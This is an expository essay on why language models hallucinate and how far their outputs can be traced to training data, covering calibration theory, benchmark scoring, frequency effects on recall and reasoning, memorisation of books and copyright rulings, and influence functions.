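In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) used this estimate to predict language models' errors. If 20% of birthday facts occur exactly once in the training data, a calibrated base model should err on at least about 20% of birthday facts. The predicted errors fall on birthdays missing from the training data. The model may perfectly recall the birthdays that occur once, which only indicate how many others are missing. The 20% is a share of statements, not of people. In the small corpus above,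 half of the people appear only once.

Kalai and colleagues extended the result to prompts and to replies of "I don't know". For facts with no pattern behind them, they prove that with at least 99% probability

err ≥ *s* − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where *s* is now the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, *N* is the number of examples, and |*E*| is the number of wrong answers to each question (364 for a birthday). With *s* at 20% and δ at zero, a corpus of a million examples guarantees an error rate of only 7.7%, because the third term is still large. A billion examples guarantee 18.9%. They also prove that some calibrated estimator can keep the rate at or below 20.0% with the same billion examples, so the theory leaves very little room on either side.

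The prediction covers only facts that can't be worked out from other facts. Kalai and Vempala's example is a report that a woman had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. If half of all such reports appear only once in the training data, a calibrated model would invent about half of the ones it writes. Authors advertise their published articles, and most references appear many times, so there is no statistical reason for a model to invent them. But invented references were among the most notorious early hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala suggest that the models may have lacked the capacity to store every title along with everything else. They find no statistical reason for errors in arithmetic either, since a model could learn the rules.

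When a model gets an existing pattern wrong, the cause may be the kind of model. Kalai and colleagues give the example of an n-gram model that predicts each word from only the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He", the previous two words are "out of", so the model must give "her mind" the same probability in both cases. It will be wrong at least half the time across the two, however much text it is trained on. They explain a newer failure similarly. DeepSeek-V3, a large open model from China, answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which the network receives in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE". DeepSeek-R1, trained to reason at length before answering, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one.

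### Is next-word prediction to blame?

Kalai and colleagues reject the common explanation that language models hallucinate because they commit to each word before considering the next, and they remark that people also produce one word at a time. Their theorems apply to density estimation in general, which means fitting any probability distribution to data, and the proofs do not involve words or neural networks. The probability of a document is the product of its next-token probabilities, so any distribution over whole documents can also be written as a next-token predictor. A system that composed an entire page at once would therefore face the same minimum error rate if its developers had fitted it to the same text.

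This argument does not account for limits on computation. A real network may start a sentence it cannot finish truthfully, and Kalai and Vempala accept that this could cause further errors in practice. But the minimum error rate comes from estimation itself, so it supports describing a model's outputs as estimates while undermining the version of that description that attributes the errors to next-word prediction.

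Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, looked for the simplest property that makes hallucination unavoidable. They use "innovation" for the total probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. If the training data are all true, a false statement can't be among them, so every model that hallucinates must innovate. The converse requires that true statements be rare among all possible statements and that every statement outside the data be equally likely to be true, given the data. If one unseen statement in a thousand is true and a model gives 20% of its probability to unseen statements, its expected hallucination rate is 19.98%, no matter how it divides the 20% among them.

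Calibration plays no part in that calculation, so giving it up helps only if the model also stops producing new statements. Das and Srivastava also conclude that more training data alone cannot eliminate hallucination in a model that innovates. Kalai and Vempala's bound weakened as the corpus grew unless they made a further assumption, so a large enough corpus might still have eliminated hallucination. Das and Srivastava remove the dependence on corpus size without that assumption.

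The theorem's second assumption, that one unseen statement is as likely as another, is reasonable for birthdays and lunches but fails for statements that follow a rule. The statement "572 < 120523", an example from Kalai and Vempala, may appear in no corpus, but a model that had learned to compare numbers would rate it far more likely than its opposite. The theorem applies only where there are no such rules to learn, so we can't use it to determine whether models learn them. It also doesn't support the claim about limits, because it assumes from the start that models go wrong as soon as they leave their data.

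### Confidence in a meaning

The theory also predicts that base models should be well calibrated, but calibration over tokens would be a weak achievement. As Kalai and Vempala point out, a model that looks back only two words can have perfectly calibrated token probabilities and still write gibberish. Readers need the model to be right as often as its confidence in an answer implies. That confidence is harder to measure, because the probability of one answer is split among different wordings, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris".

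In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple (2025) directly measured a model's confidence in the meaning of its answers. They showed the model five examples of the desired format, had it answer each question 50 times at a temperature of 1, and grouped the answers by meaning. For most mathematical answers, they compared the final results as text. For the rest, they had another model, Qwen3-14B, extract short answers and decide which were equivalent, so "Seattle" and "Seattle, WA" counted as the same answer. They took the largest group as the model's answer and its share of the 50 as the model's confidence. If 35 answers mean "Paris", the confidence is 70%, and a calibrated model should be right on 70% of the questions it answers with that confidence.

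They ran more than 650 such experiments on models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The math questions came from GSM8K, which contains school word problems, and OpenMathInstruct-2, which is mostly at competition level. The factual questions came from TriviaQA and from SimpleQA, which was built from questions that were hard for earlier OpenAI models. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, even those with under a billion parameters. More accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones.

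Pretraining doesn't directly target this calibration, since the loss never refers to meanings, but Nakkiran and colleagues explain it as a by-product. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them. If we count only whether the answer has the meaning the model gives the most probability, its average log loss is about 0.696. Cutting its confidence to 60% would lower that to 0.673. Training tends to make easy improvements like this one, and when none are left, the model is calibrated.

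The model has to make the adjustment token by token. To lower the chance of a "Paris" answer, it must change the probabilities of its first word, so before writing anything it needs some indication of how likely it is to give that answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind would bring further gains. They assume that training removes these gains, and they support the assumption with partial proofs and a test. For the test, they added a small set of extra parameters to each of five base models and trained them to predict the spread of the model's own answers directly from the question. Calibration tended to be good where this spread was easy to predict.

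A calibrated model can still hallucinate. A calibrated base model with no information about a birthday would scatter its 50 answers over the calendar, so its confidence in any one date would rightly be low. But a user who asks once sees one definite date and not the spread that would reveal the uncertainty. Kalai asked DeepSeek-V3 for his own birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

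### How post-training and reasoning break calibration

The explanation depends on log loss, so it gives no reason to expect calibration from training with a different loss. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B, an open model. The base model and a version with only instruction tuning, which uses log loss, were better calibrated than the third version, which also had preference alignment and was badly miscalibrated. Most poorly calibrated post-trained models were overconfident.

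The biased coin suggests why. A model that always gives the best guess would say "heads" in all 50 samples, so its measured confidence would be 100%, but it would be right on only 60% of tosses. By this test it is badly overconfident, even if it contains an accurate estimate of the coin's bias.

Long reasoning breaks calibration for a different reason. A model that works through a problem in writing usually cannot predict at the first token which answer it will reach, so training cannot easily adjust the probabilities in advance. Base models that reasoned through the school problems were underconfident. Their most common answer was nearly always right, but mistakes in individual attempts kept its share of the 50 attempts well below 100%. Post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on the school problems and overconfident on the harder ones. The same base models were calibrated when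 they had to answer the mathematical questions immediately, so the subject did not cause the miscalibration.

### How often do current models guess?

A post-trained model could in principle decline whenever its confidence is low. Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks discourage this. Of ten popular ones they examined, nine give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, therefore scores better on average than "I don't know". They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so the expected score from answering is −1 at 80% confidence and +0.5 at 95%.

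The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes a benchmark of factual recall that does penalise mistakes. Its *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports that, at the benchmark's launch, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the share of the questions a model didn't get right on which it gave a wrong answer instead of a partial one or none. The rates below come from the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and results page for the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

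| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| LFM3-1.7B | – | 8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

The hallucination rate is an imperfect measure of a model's tendency to guess, which is how Artificial Analysis describes it. A calibrated model that answers 80 questions with 90% confidence and declines 20 others would get 72 right and 8 wrong. Its hallucination rate would be 8 out of 28, or 29%, even though it answered only when it was 90% confident. The rate alone is also a poor guide to how many false statements a user will see, because that depends on accuracy too. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and a net score (right answers minus wrong ones) of 67, so it must have answered about 12%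 of all questions wrongly, which is more than half of the questions it didn't get right.

Still, the differences in the table are large enough to need an explanation, and how much a model knows doesn't explain them. GPT-6.2 Astra is second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy but has one of the higher hallucination rates, while LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has one of the lowest. Accuracy does track model size closely, as Artificial Analysis (2025) noted when Gemini 3 Pro ranked first in accuracy with a hallucination rate of 88%. This fits the idea that larger models recall more of their data.

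Successive models from the same developer give better evidence about the cause. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the rate fell by 38 percentage points between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 56% and 55% in Artificial Analysis' results. OpenAI's rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with only a modest gain in accuracy, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). If better coverage of facts had caused these drops, accuracy should have risen much more. Post-training is the likelier cause, though the developers may also have changed the pretraining corpus. The two results for Gemini 4 Carbon suggest that the effort setting also affects the rate, and this setting changes how long a model works on a question without retraining it.

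The synthetic corpus in *It's All Training* suggests that pretraining data can also affect guessing, if developers design the data for that purpose. Kalai and colleagues' theorem allows for this. If people in a corpus often admit they don't know, a model trained on it can be calibrated and still decline often, because "I don't know" is then an accurate estimate of what comes next.

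## How closely do outputs follow counts in the training data?

Turing's method for estimating unseen cases helps predict how many birthdays a base model will get wrong, but not which date it will write for any one person. The claim about tracing requires an explanation of each output, which counts provide for an n-gram model. Researchers have looked for a similar explanation in neural models by trying to reproduce a model's predictions from counts and by checking whether accuracy depends on how often a fact, number or task appears in the data. They have found strong links with both methods, but the links are better at predicting when a model will be right than at explaining how it got its answer.

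### Matching a network with counting rules

Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, tested how well simple counting rules could reproduce a network's predictions. Each rule takes up to seven tokens of context and keeps, drops or marginalises each one. A kept token must appear in the same position in a matching passage, a dropped token is treated as if the context had never contained it, and a marginalised token can be replaced by any token. The rule then finds every matching passage in the training data and calculates how often each possible token comes next.

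One of Nguyen's examples is the context "the tired dog". Suppose that only three words ever follow it in the training data, and that a network gives them the probabilities in the last row. All the numbers here are invented.

| What happens to "tired" | Passages that match | "slept" | "barked" | "ran" | Distance from network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | "the tired dog" | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
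| Drop | "the dog" | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Marginalise | "the (any word) dog" | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| *Network's prediction* | – | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | – |

The distance is half the sum of the differences between the two sets of probabilities, ignoring minus signs. It is 0 if the two are identical and 1 if they have no words in common. Marginalising "tired" gives the closest match here, so Nguyen's method would use that rule to describe this prediction. The rule and the network also both give "barked" the highest probability.

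Nguyen trained a network with 160 million parameters on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-4, and tested it on stories held out from training. The best rule and the network had the same top choice for 79% of tokens. For a network with 1.4 billion parameters trained on Wikipedia, they agreed on 68%. The rules sometimes reproduced the network's wrong predictions. After the words "Roxy loved to", one story continues with "climb", but the network's top choice was "play". A rule that looked up a full stop followed by any one token and then "loved to" also gave "play".

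These percentages are less impressive than they sound, because Nguyen chose the best rule for each prediction after the network had made it. The three rules in the table each rank a different word first, so one of them would have agreed with the network whichever of those words it ranked first. With seven tokens of context, there are several hundred rules to choose from. Nguyen points out that a set with one rule predicting each word in the vocabulary could reach 100% agreement without describing anything. As a check, Nguyen measured the average distance between the network's predictions and the best rule's on TinyStories, which fell from 0.74 with one token of context to 0.27 with seven. The larger sets of rules do describe the predictions better, but even with seven tokens, the best rule puts on average about a quarter of its probability on different tokens than the network does.

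A rule fixed in advance gives a fairer test. Nguyen's baseline finds the longest run of recent tokens, up to seven, that occurs in the training data, and predicts the next token from counts of what follows that run. Its top prediction matched the network's 57% of the time on TinyStories and 44% on Wikipedia. The rest of the agreement comes partly from more flexible rules and partly from choosing the rule in hindsight.

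Nguyen says the results describe the network's predictions but don't explain them, since the method can't predict which rule will fit. This leaves a serious gap in the claim about tracing, because knowing which words in a story matter for the next one could be most of what the network has learned, and the counts don't show which words those are. Nguyen adds that the best current models clearly go beyond such rules, for example when they write a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics.

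### Do larger models follow counts less closely?

Within the range of sizes Nguyen tested, model size had little effect on how often the best rule agreed with the model. On Wikipedia, the models' accuracy rose from 50% to 55% between 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, while the best rule's agreement with them stayed at about 64% or 65%. The best rule was chosen in a slightly different way for this comparison.

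In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) tested more than 1,400 snapshots of models with up to 12 billion parameters, taken at different stages of pretraining. For each snapshot, they fitted an equation that predicted the log-probability the model gave a word from the word's overall frequency, its frequency after the preceding four words, and its similarity in meaning to the context. The equation used the same weights for every word, so it could not be adjusted afterward to suit each prediction. None of the test sentences appeared in the training data.

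The equation fit best early in training, when it explained between 86% and 98% of the variation in the models' log-probabilities. The fit then got worse, most in the largest models, but after the first few training steps the equation always explained at least half of the variation. As the fit declined in the largest models, they were already beginning to outperform the smaller ones on standard benchmarks. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that by then these models' predictions reflect more complex cues.

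Anything that predicts English well will correlate with these counts, because common words are more likely to come next, and so are words that often follow the last four. The guesses of a person who was good at Shannon's guessing game would correlate with them too. So even "half of the variation" doesn't mean that counting produces half of the output. There is some more direct evidence of counting, since *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) describes small parts of language models that predict each token from the one before it. Michaelov and colleagues cite evidence that these parts persist throughout training, though they become less distinct. Michaelov and colleagues also found that models give common words more probability than the counts of longer sequences justify.

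Researchers can only do this kind of study when developers publish the training data, which rules out the leading commercial models. Twelve billion parameters is also small by current standards.

### Common facts and rare facts

Language models recall a fact more often when more of their training documents mention it. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) counted the documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, was right about 25% of the time when there were around ten such documents and over 55% of the time when there were around 10,000. The counts are rough, because only a third of the documents in a sample of 300 contained enough information to answer the question.

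This is a correlation, and questions about obscure facts might be harder for some other reason. To test for causation, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters, then trained another after deleting every relevant document for a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the corpus. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. On questions that had few, both models did about equally badly. The second model also had 30% less training, but that alone would not explain why accuracy fell mainly on the well-documented facts. The experiment is good evidence that the documents cause the recall. It is weaker evidence of how much accuracy would improve if a fact appeared in a hundred documents instead of ten, because the deletions took every count to zero.

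In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025), Liu, Wang and colleagues tested OLMo-7B, a model whose training data are fully open, on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. The probability of recalling a fact rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of documents that mention its subject and object together, with a correlation of 0.93.

Frequency is a weaker guide to whether a model recalls an individual fact. For each language, Liu and colleagues found the document count that best separated the facts the model recalled from those it didn't. That cutoff classified 82% of facts correctly in English and 60% in Spanish. The model recalled about 80% of the English facts, so predicting "recalled" every time would have done nearly as well in English.

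The model also recalled many facts that were rare in the language of the question. In Korean, it got 238 facts right that appeared in fewer documents than the best cutoff of 402. Liu and colleagues attribute most cases like this to transfer from English, where the same facts are common. The model's internal representations of these facts were closer to their English versions than its representations of the rare facts it got wrong. If this explanation is right, the relevant count includes statements of a fact in any language, so counting Korean word sequences cannot measure it. Liu and colleagues did not test this causally, which would have required altering the training data.

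In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) improved the counting by labelling the people, places and organisations in English Wikipedia. "Buffalo" the city has a different label from "Buffalo" the football team, and "the team" counts as a mention of the team it refers to. They trained 12 models on the labelled text, each with up to a billion parameters. The number of passages that mention both a question's subject and its answer predicted the models' recall better than the number that mention either one alone, or than Wikipedia page views.

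But here too, frequency didn't fully determine which facts the model learned or forgot. Between one snapshot and the next, the largest model forgot 5.2% of the facts that had appeared more than 1,000 times in that stretch of training and learned 8% of those that had appeared ten times or fewer. Gottesman and colleagues found that wording may also matter. Among common facts, the ones the model got right were more likely to appear in passages that named both the subject and the answer instead of using a pronoun or a description. This is another correlation, and they suggest testing it by rewriting the passages.

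### Arithmetic and ciphers

Recall naturally depends on exposure, since nobody can work out a fact like Dante's birthplace by reasoning. Frequency effects are harder to reconcile with the view that models reason if they appear on tasks with a definite procedure. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) gave arithmetic problems to GPT-J-6B, an open model from 2021. Given two worked examples, it multiplied correctly 36% of the time on average. Its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of numbers than for the least common tenth, even though the rarer numbers also appeared millions of times in the training data. For addition, average accuracy was 88% and the gap was 17 points. There was almost no gap for converting decades to years, which only requires appending a zero.

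Razeghi and colleagues argue that a model that had learned to multiply should do about as well with 23 as with 24. The gap suggests that GPT-J had not learned a general method. However, the researchers didn't change the training data, and common numbers may be easier for other reasons. Round numbers such as 10 and 50 are both common and easy to multiply by.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued in *Embers of Autoregression* that a system trained to predict internet text should do better when the correct answer is a probable piece of text, even if the task is deterministic. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes this argument as Bayesian. Suppose a model is decoding a message and its reading of the letters favours the correct answer over a rival by 20 to 1. If the rival is 100 times as common in ordinary text, the combined odds are 5 to 1 in favour of the rival.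 A model that decoded every letter perfectly would rule out the rival however common it was, so the prediction applies to models that carry out the procedure imperfectly.

One of their tests used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 12, GPT-4 decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". The wrong answer is fluent English, as predicted. GPT-4 decoded the same sentence correctly with a shift of 13, which is over 100 times as common on the internet because people use it to hide spoilers and jokes. GPT-4 could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but failed when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

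McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on a preview version of o1, an OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. The table compares its results with GPT-4's.

| Model and task | Probable answers | Improbable answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, decoding a shift cipher | 51% | 13% |
| GPT-4, reversing a list of words | 97% | 53% |
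| o1, decoding a shift cipher | 92% | 47% |

The o1 figures are for the most and least probable groups of answers. The model was much more accurate than GPT-4, but its accuracy still depended heavily on how probable the answer was, and it tended to use more reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable. How common the task was had less effect than before. For example, o1 correctly formed acronyms from the first letters of words 100% of the time and from the second letters 99.9% of the time, though it used far more tokens on the second task. The difference in accuracy between common and rare tasks reappeared when McCoy and colleagues made the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was substantially better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse.

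There appears to be no published repeat of the output-probability test on models released in 2025 or 2026. The closest studies vary something else:

- *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that o4-mini, a later OpenAI reasoning model, did much better than GPT-4o on the Atbash cipher, which is rarer than the shift cipher. This is evidence about rare tasks, not improbable answers.
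- *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) had Gemini 2.5 models shift each letter by one place, but varied the length of the text and the size of the alphabet.
- *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) proposes asking models which shift produced a string of random letters. No shift is more plausible than another, so any consistent preference must come from the model.

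The o1 results are more than two years old and are a poor guide to how accurately current models decode ciphers. It is an open question whether current models still do better on probable answers. Many can write and run a program to do the decoding, which McCoy and colleagues suggested as a possible remedy.

### When the answer has never appeared

Most of the evidence above supports the claim that frequency affects accuracy, so a model does better with common facts, tasks and answers. The claim about tracing depends on a different claim, that a model produces particular words because they often appeared together in the training data.

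In the cipher tests, GPT-4 seems to have replaced the correct phrases with common ones in its sentence about the apocalypse. But o1 decoded the least probable messages correctly 47% of the time. A preference for common text would have made those correct answers less likely, so something else must have produced them.

People's accuracy also depends on frequency. A pupil who has practised the five times table more than the seventeen will make fewer mistakes with the fives, but we would not conclude that the pupil can't multiply. Someone reading a smudged letter relies on what the writer is likely to have said, much as GPT-4 seems to have done with the cipher. Michaelov and colleagues borrowed their statistical method from studies of human readers, in which researchers have tried to separate the effects of word frequency, context and similarity in meaning, with varying results.

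The models resemble people only in part. Kandpal and colleagues found that people answering questions with the relevant text in front of them did best on the rarest facts, the opposite of the models' pattern. This tested their reading, though, not their memory. A person who knows how to decode a shift cipher can check each letter, and would be unlikely to turn "planned from the beginning" into "the apocalypse".

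The best way to separate the two claims is to control how often a task appears in training and then test the model on examples that never appeared. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) did this in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, using OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. They picked 100 tokens at random and invented two tasks that ordinary text was unlikely to contain. One was to compare two tokens according to a hidden order, and the other was to add two tokens as if they were numbers on a clock face, where the total wraps round to the start. They put half of each task's 10,000 possible pairs into the pretraining data, at rates from about 1,000 examples per batch to one example every ten batches, and kept the other half for testing.

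How often a task appeared in the training data had a large causal effect on whether models learned it. Models learned common tasks more easily, and only the larger models learned the rare ones. Huang and colleagues attribute this to competition for the network's parameters. In their account, training on ordinary text overwrites what a small model learned from one example of a rare task before the next example appears, while a larger model retains enough to build on.

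But the models that learned a task well also correctly answered test pairs that had never appeared in training with their answers. Although frequency determined whether a model learned the task, the model could not have found these answers by counting how often each followed its pair, because that count was zero. The models must have learned something about the order of the tokens or how to add them, and Huang and colleagues found matching structures inside the networks. The tasks were artificial and the models fairly small, so the experiment can't show how often commercial models produce answers this way.

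How well the models learned a task depended on the spacing of its examples as well as their number. Huang and colleagues gave some models one example of the comparison task in every batch and others 100 examples in every hundredth batch. The totals were the same, but the models with the longer gaps learned the task less well.

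## Can an output be traced to particular training documents?

Counts help to predict when a model will be right, but the claim about tracing needs particular documents. Suppose a model says that Dante was born in Florence. A training document could bear on that answer in three ways:

- It matches the output, because it contains the same run of words.
- It influences the output, because a model trained without it would have given that answer a different probability.
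- It states the answer, in whatever words or language.

One document may do all three or only one. Thousands of web pages state where Dante was born, and deleting any one of them would probably change very little. The words "born in Florence" also appear in biographies of other people. Researchers need a different method for each relation, and the methods often identify different documents.

### Finding the same words

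*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that searches for exact matches between a model's response and its training data. It works with the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, whose training data are public. For one of these models, it searches 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens), including the post-training data.

The tool first finds every run of tokens in the response that also occurs in the data, ignoring runs that are part of a longer match. A run can't continue past the end of a sentence or start in the middle of a word. Most of these runs are ordinary phrases, so the tool multiplies the corpus frequencies of the tokens in each run and keeps the runs with the lowest products, about one for every 20 tokens of the response. Two tokens that each make up a millionth of the corpus have a product of 10⁻¹², while four that each make up a hundredth have a product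 of 10⁻⁸, so a short run of rare tokens can rank above a longer run of common ones.

For each remaining run, the tool fetches up to ten documents and ranks them with BM25, a standard search-engine formula that scores documents by the distinctive words they share with a query. Here the query is the user's prompt plus the response. The search takes only about 4.5 seconds on average because the index lists every position in the training data in dictionary order of the text that starts there. If a phrase is missing, the tool can compare it with the entries just before and after where it would appear to find how much of its beginning does occur in the data.

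In one example, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and the tool found the same words on web pages that the user could inspect. In another, OLMo wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, and the tool matched the phrase "I'm going on an adventure" to hobbit fan fiction. When OLMo solved a competition math problem, its calculation that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten appeared word for word in the post-training data.

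Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the retrieved documents as causes of the output or as evidence that it is true. In the mathematics example, anyone who applies the textbook formula to ten and four will write nearly the same line, so we would expect a match whether the model copied it or worked it out. The lack of a match is also weak evidence of originality, because the tool can't detect a paraphrase or a translation.

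### How much text do models memorise?

Longer matches are better evidence of copying. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation, in which a model's parameters store a piece of training text in some form, from extraction, in which the model reproduces that text. Researchers usually require a nearly exact match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, to treat an output as evidence of memorisation. Even if a model gave every token of a passage a probability of 90%, it would reproduce 50 in a row only about 0.5% of the time.

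In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, gave the model 50 tokens at each step, and multiplied together the probabilities it assigned to each of the next 50 tokens. They counted a passage as extracted if the result was at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token.

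By this test, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books, but almost all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. Passages that the model would reproduce at least half the time made up about 43% of the Harry Potter book, compared with 0.1% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the writers who sued Meta. The model wrote out nearly all of the Harry Potter book when given only its first few words.

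As a check, Cooper and colleagues ran the same test on books published after the model's training ended. In one of them, every passage had a probability below 10⁻¹³%, except the copyright notice and some popular quotations. Chance is therefore a very poor explanation for the Harry Potter result.

Developers can make commercial models refuse such requests, but this doesn't remove the text from the parameters. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) recovered 77% of the same Harry Potter book from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70% from Grok 3, although most of its experiments recovered 10% or less of a book.

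Some higher figures rest on much weaker evidence. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reports that fine-tuned commercial models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book, but Cooper criticises how it measured this. The paper counted any five-word run that matched the book, though a model could easily write "two cups on the table" without having seen the book. It also pooled the matches from 100 attempts at each excerpt and used prompts that contained detailed summaries of the excerpts. In 24 of the paper's 243 results, the model reproduced 20% to 51% of the book by this measure, but no single attempt reproduced more than 20 words in a row from its excerpt. Cooper accepts that the longest matches, some of them hundreds of words long, are genuine.

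The 50-token test can also miss copying when the model changes a few tokens. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) identifies memorised passages that exact matching misses for this reason.

Identifying the text a model has memorised doesn't always identify the training document it came from, because the same passage can appear in many documents. Cooper and colleagues also tested Phi 4 on *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Phi 4's developers did not train it on whole copyrighted books, but it reproduced text from four small parts of the book, including passages from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. Both are widely quoted online, so the model probably learned them there. Even when a model was trained on the book, we can't tell from its output alone which copies of a famous quotation it learned from.

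Cooper and colleagues report that in copyright lawsuits, authors tend to describe language models as copying machines, while developers say that models contain only "statistical correlations". Both descriptions can be true of the same passage. If a context has only one continuation in the corpus, a model that minimises log loss should give that continuation a probability close to 1, so a long enough series of such estimates amounts to a copy of the passage.

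In November 2025, a Munich court ruled that storing text in this way can infringe copyright. It largely upheld a claim against OpenAI by GEMA, a German music collecting society, over lyrics by nine well-known German songwriters. GEMA argued that the chatbot reproduced large parts of the lyrics in response to simple requests, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). The court compared the outputs with the lyrics in the training data and ruled out chance because the lyrics were too long and complex, PwC's *LG München* reports. It held that GPT-4 and GPT-4o "reproducibly contained" the lyrics and that memorising them was itself a reproduction under copyright law, according to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, which lists the case as pending before the Higher Regional Court. In July 2026, the same court ordered the music generator Suno to pay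 damages, as Rath (2026) reported in *Klage der Gema*. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) says that the judges compared Suno's model to a JPEG or MP3 file, and that their ruling contradicts a British one on an image generator. An MP3 file also consists of numbers from which software rebuilds an approximation of a song, so describing a model's parameters as statistics doesn't settle whether they contain a copy.

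### What if the document had been missing?

Most outputs are not long copies. To find out whether a document influenced one of them, researchers could train a second model without the document and compare the two. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, call this the gold standard, but it needs a new training run for every document tested. Influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s, estimate the result from the finished model alone:

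change in loss on the output ≈ (1/*N*) *q*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*

Here *N* is the number of training documents, *g* is the gradient of the loss on the document, and *q* is the gradient of the loss on the output. A gradient is a list with one number per parameter, showing how steeply the loss would rise if that parameter increased. If we leave out *H*⁻¹ for now, we get *q*ᵀ*g* by multiplying each number in one list by the corresponding number in the other and adding up the results. The total is positive if the adjustments that make the document more probable also tend to make the output more probable.

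*H* is the Hessian, a table that records how each slope changes as the parameters change. In directions where the loss curves sharply, removing one document moves the parameters only a little, because a larger move would greatly raise the loss on the remaining documents. Multiplying by the inverse, *H*⁻¹, therefore gives sharply curved directions less weight than flat ones. A positive result means that removing the document would raise the loss on the output, making the output less probable.

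With only ten sentences about the sky, we can check the formula by hand. Suppose a model has a single parameter, a score for "blue" against any other word, and training has set the probability of "blue" to 0.7. The gradient is −0.3 for a sentence with "blue" and 0.7 for any other, and the Hessian is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The table compares the formula's estimates with the results of removing a sentence and counting again.

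| Sentence removed | New probability of "blue" | Estimated change in loss on "blue" | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One with "blue" | 6/9 | +0.043 | +0.049 |
| One with "grey" or "falling" | 7/9 | −0.100 | −0.105 |

The estimates are close, but all seven "blue" sentences get the same score, so the scores don't identify a source for "blue". In a corpus a thousand times larger with the same proportions, each score would be a thousand times smaller, even though the "blue" sentences together would still be the whole reason for the answer. So a document can have almost no influence because the model learned the same thing from many others.

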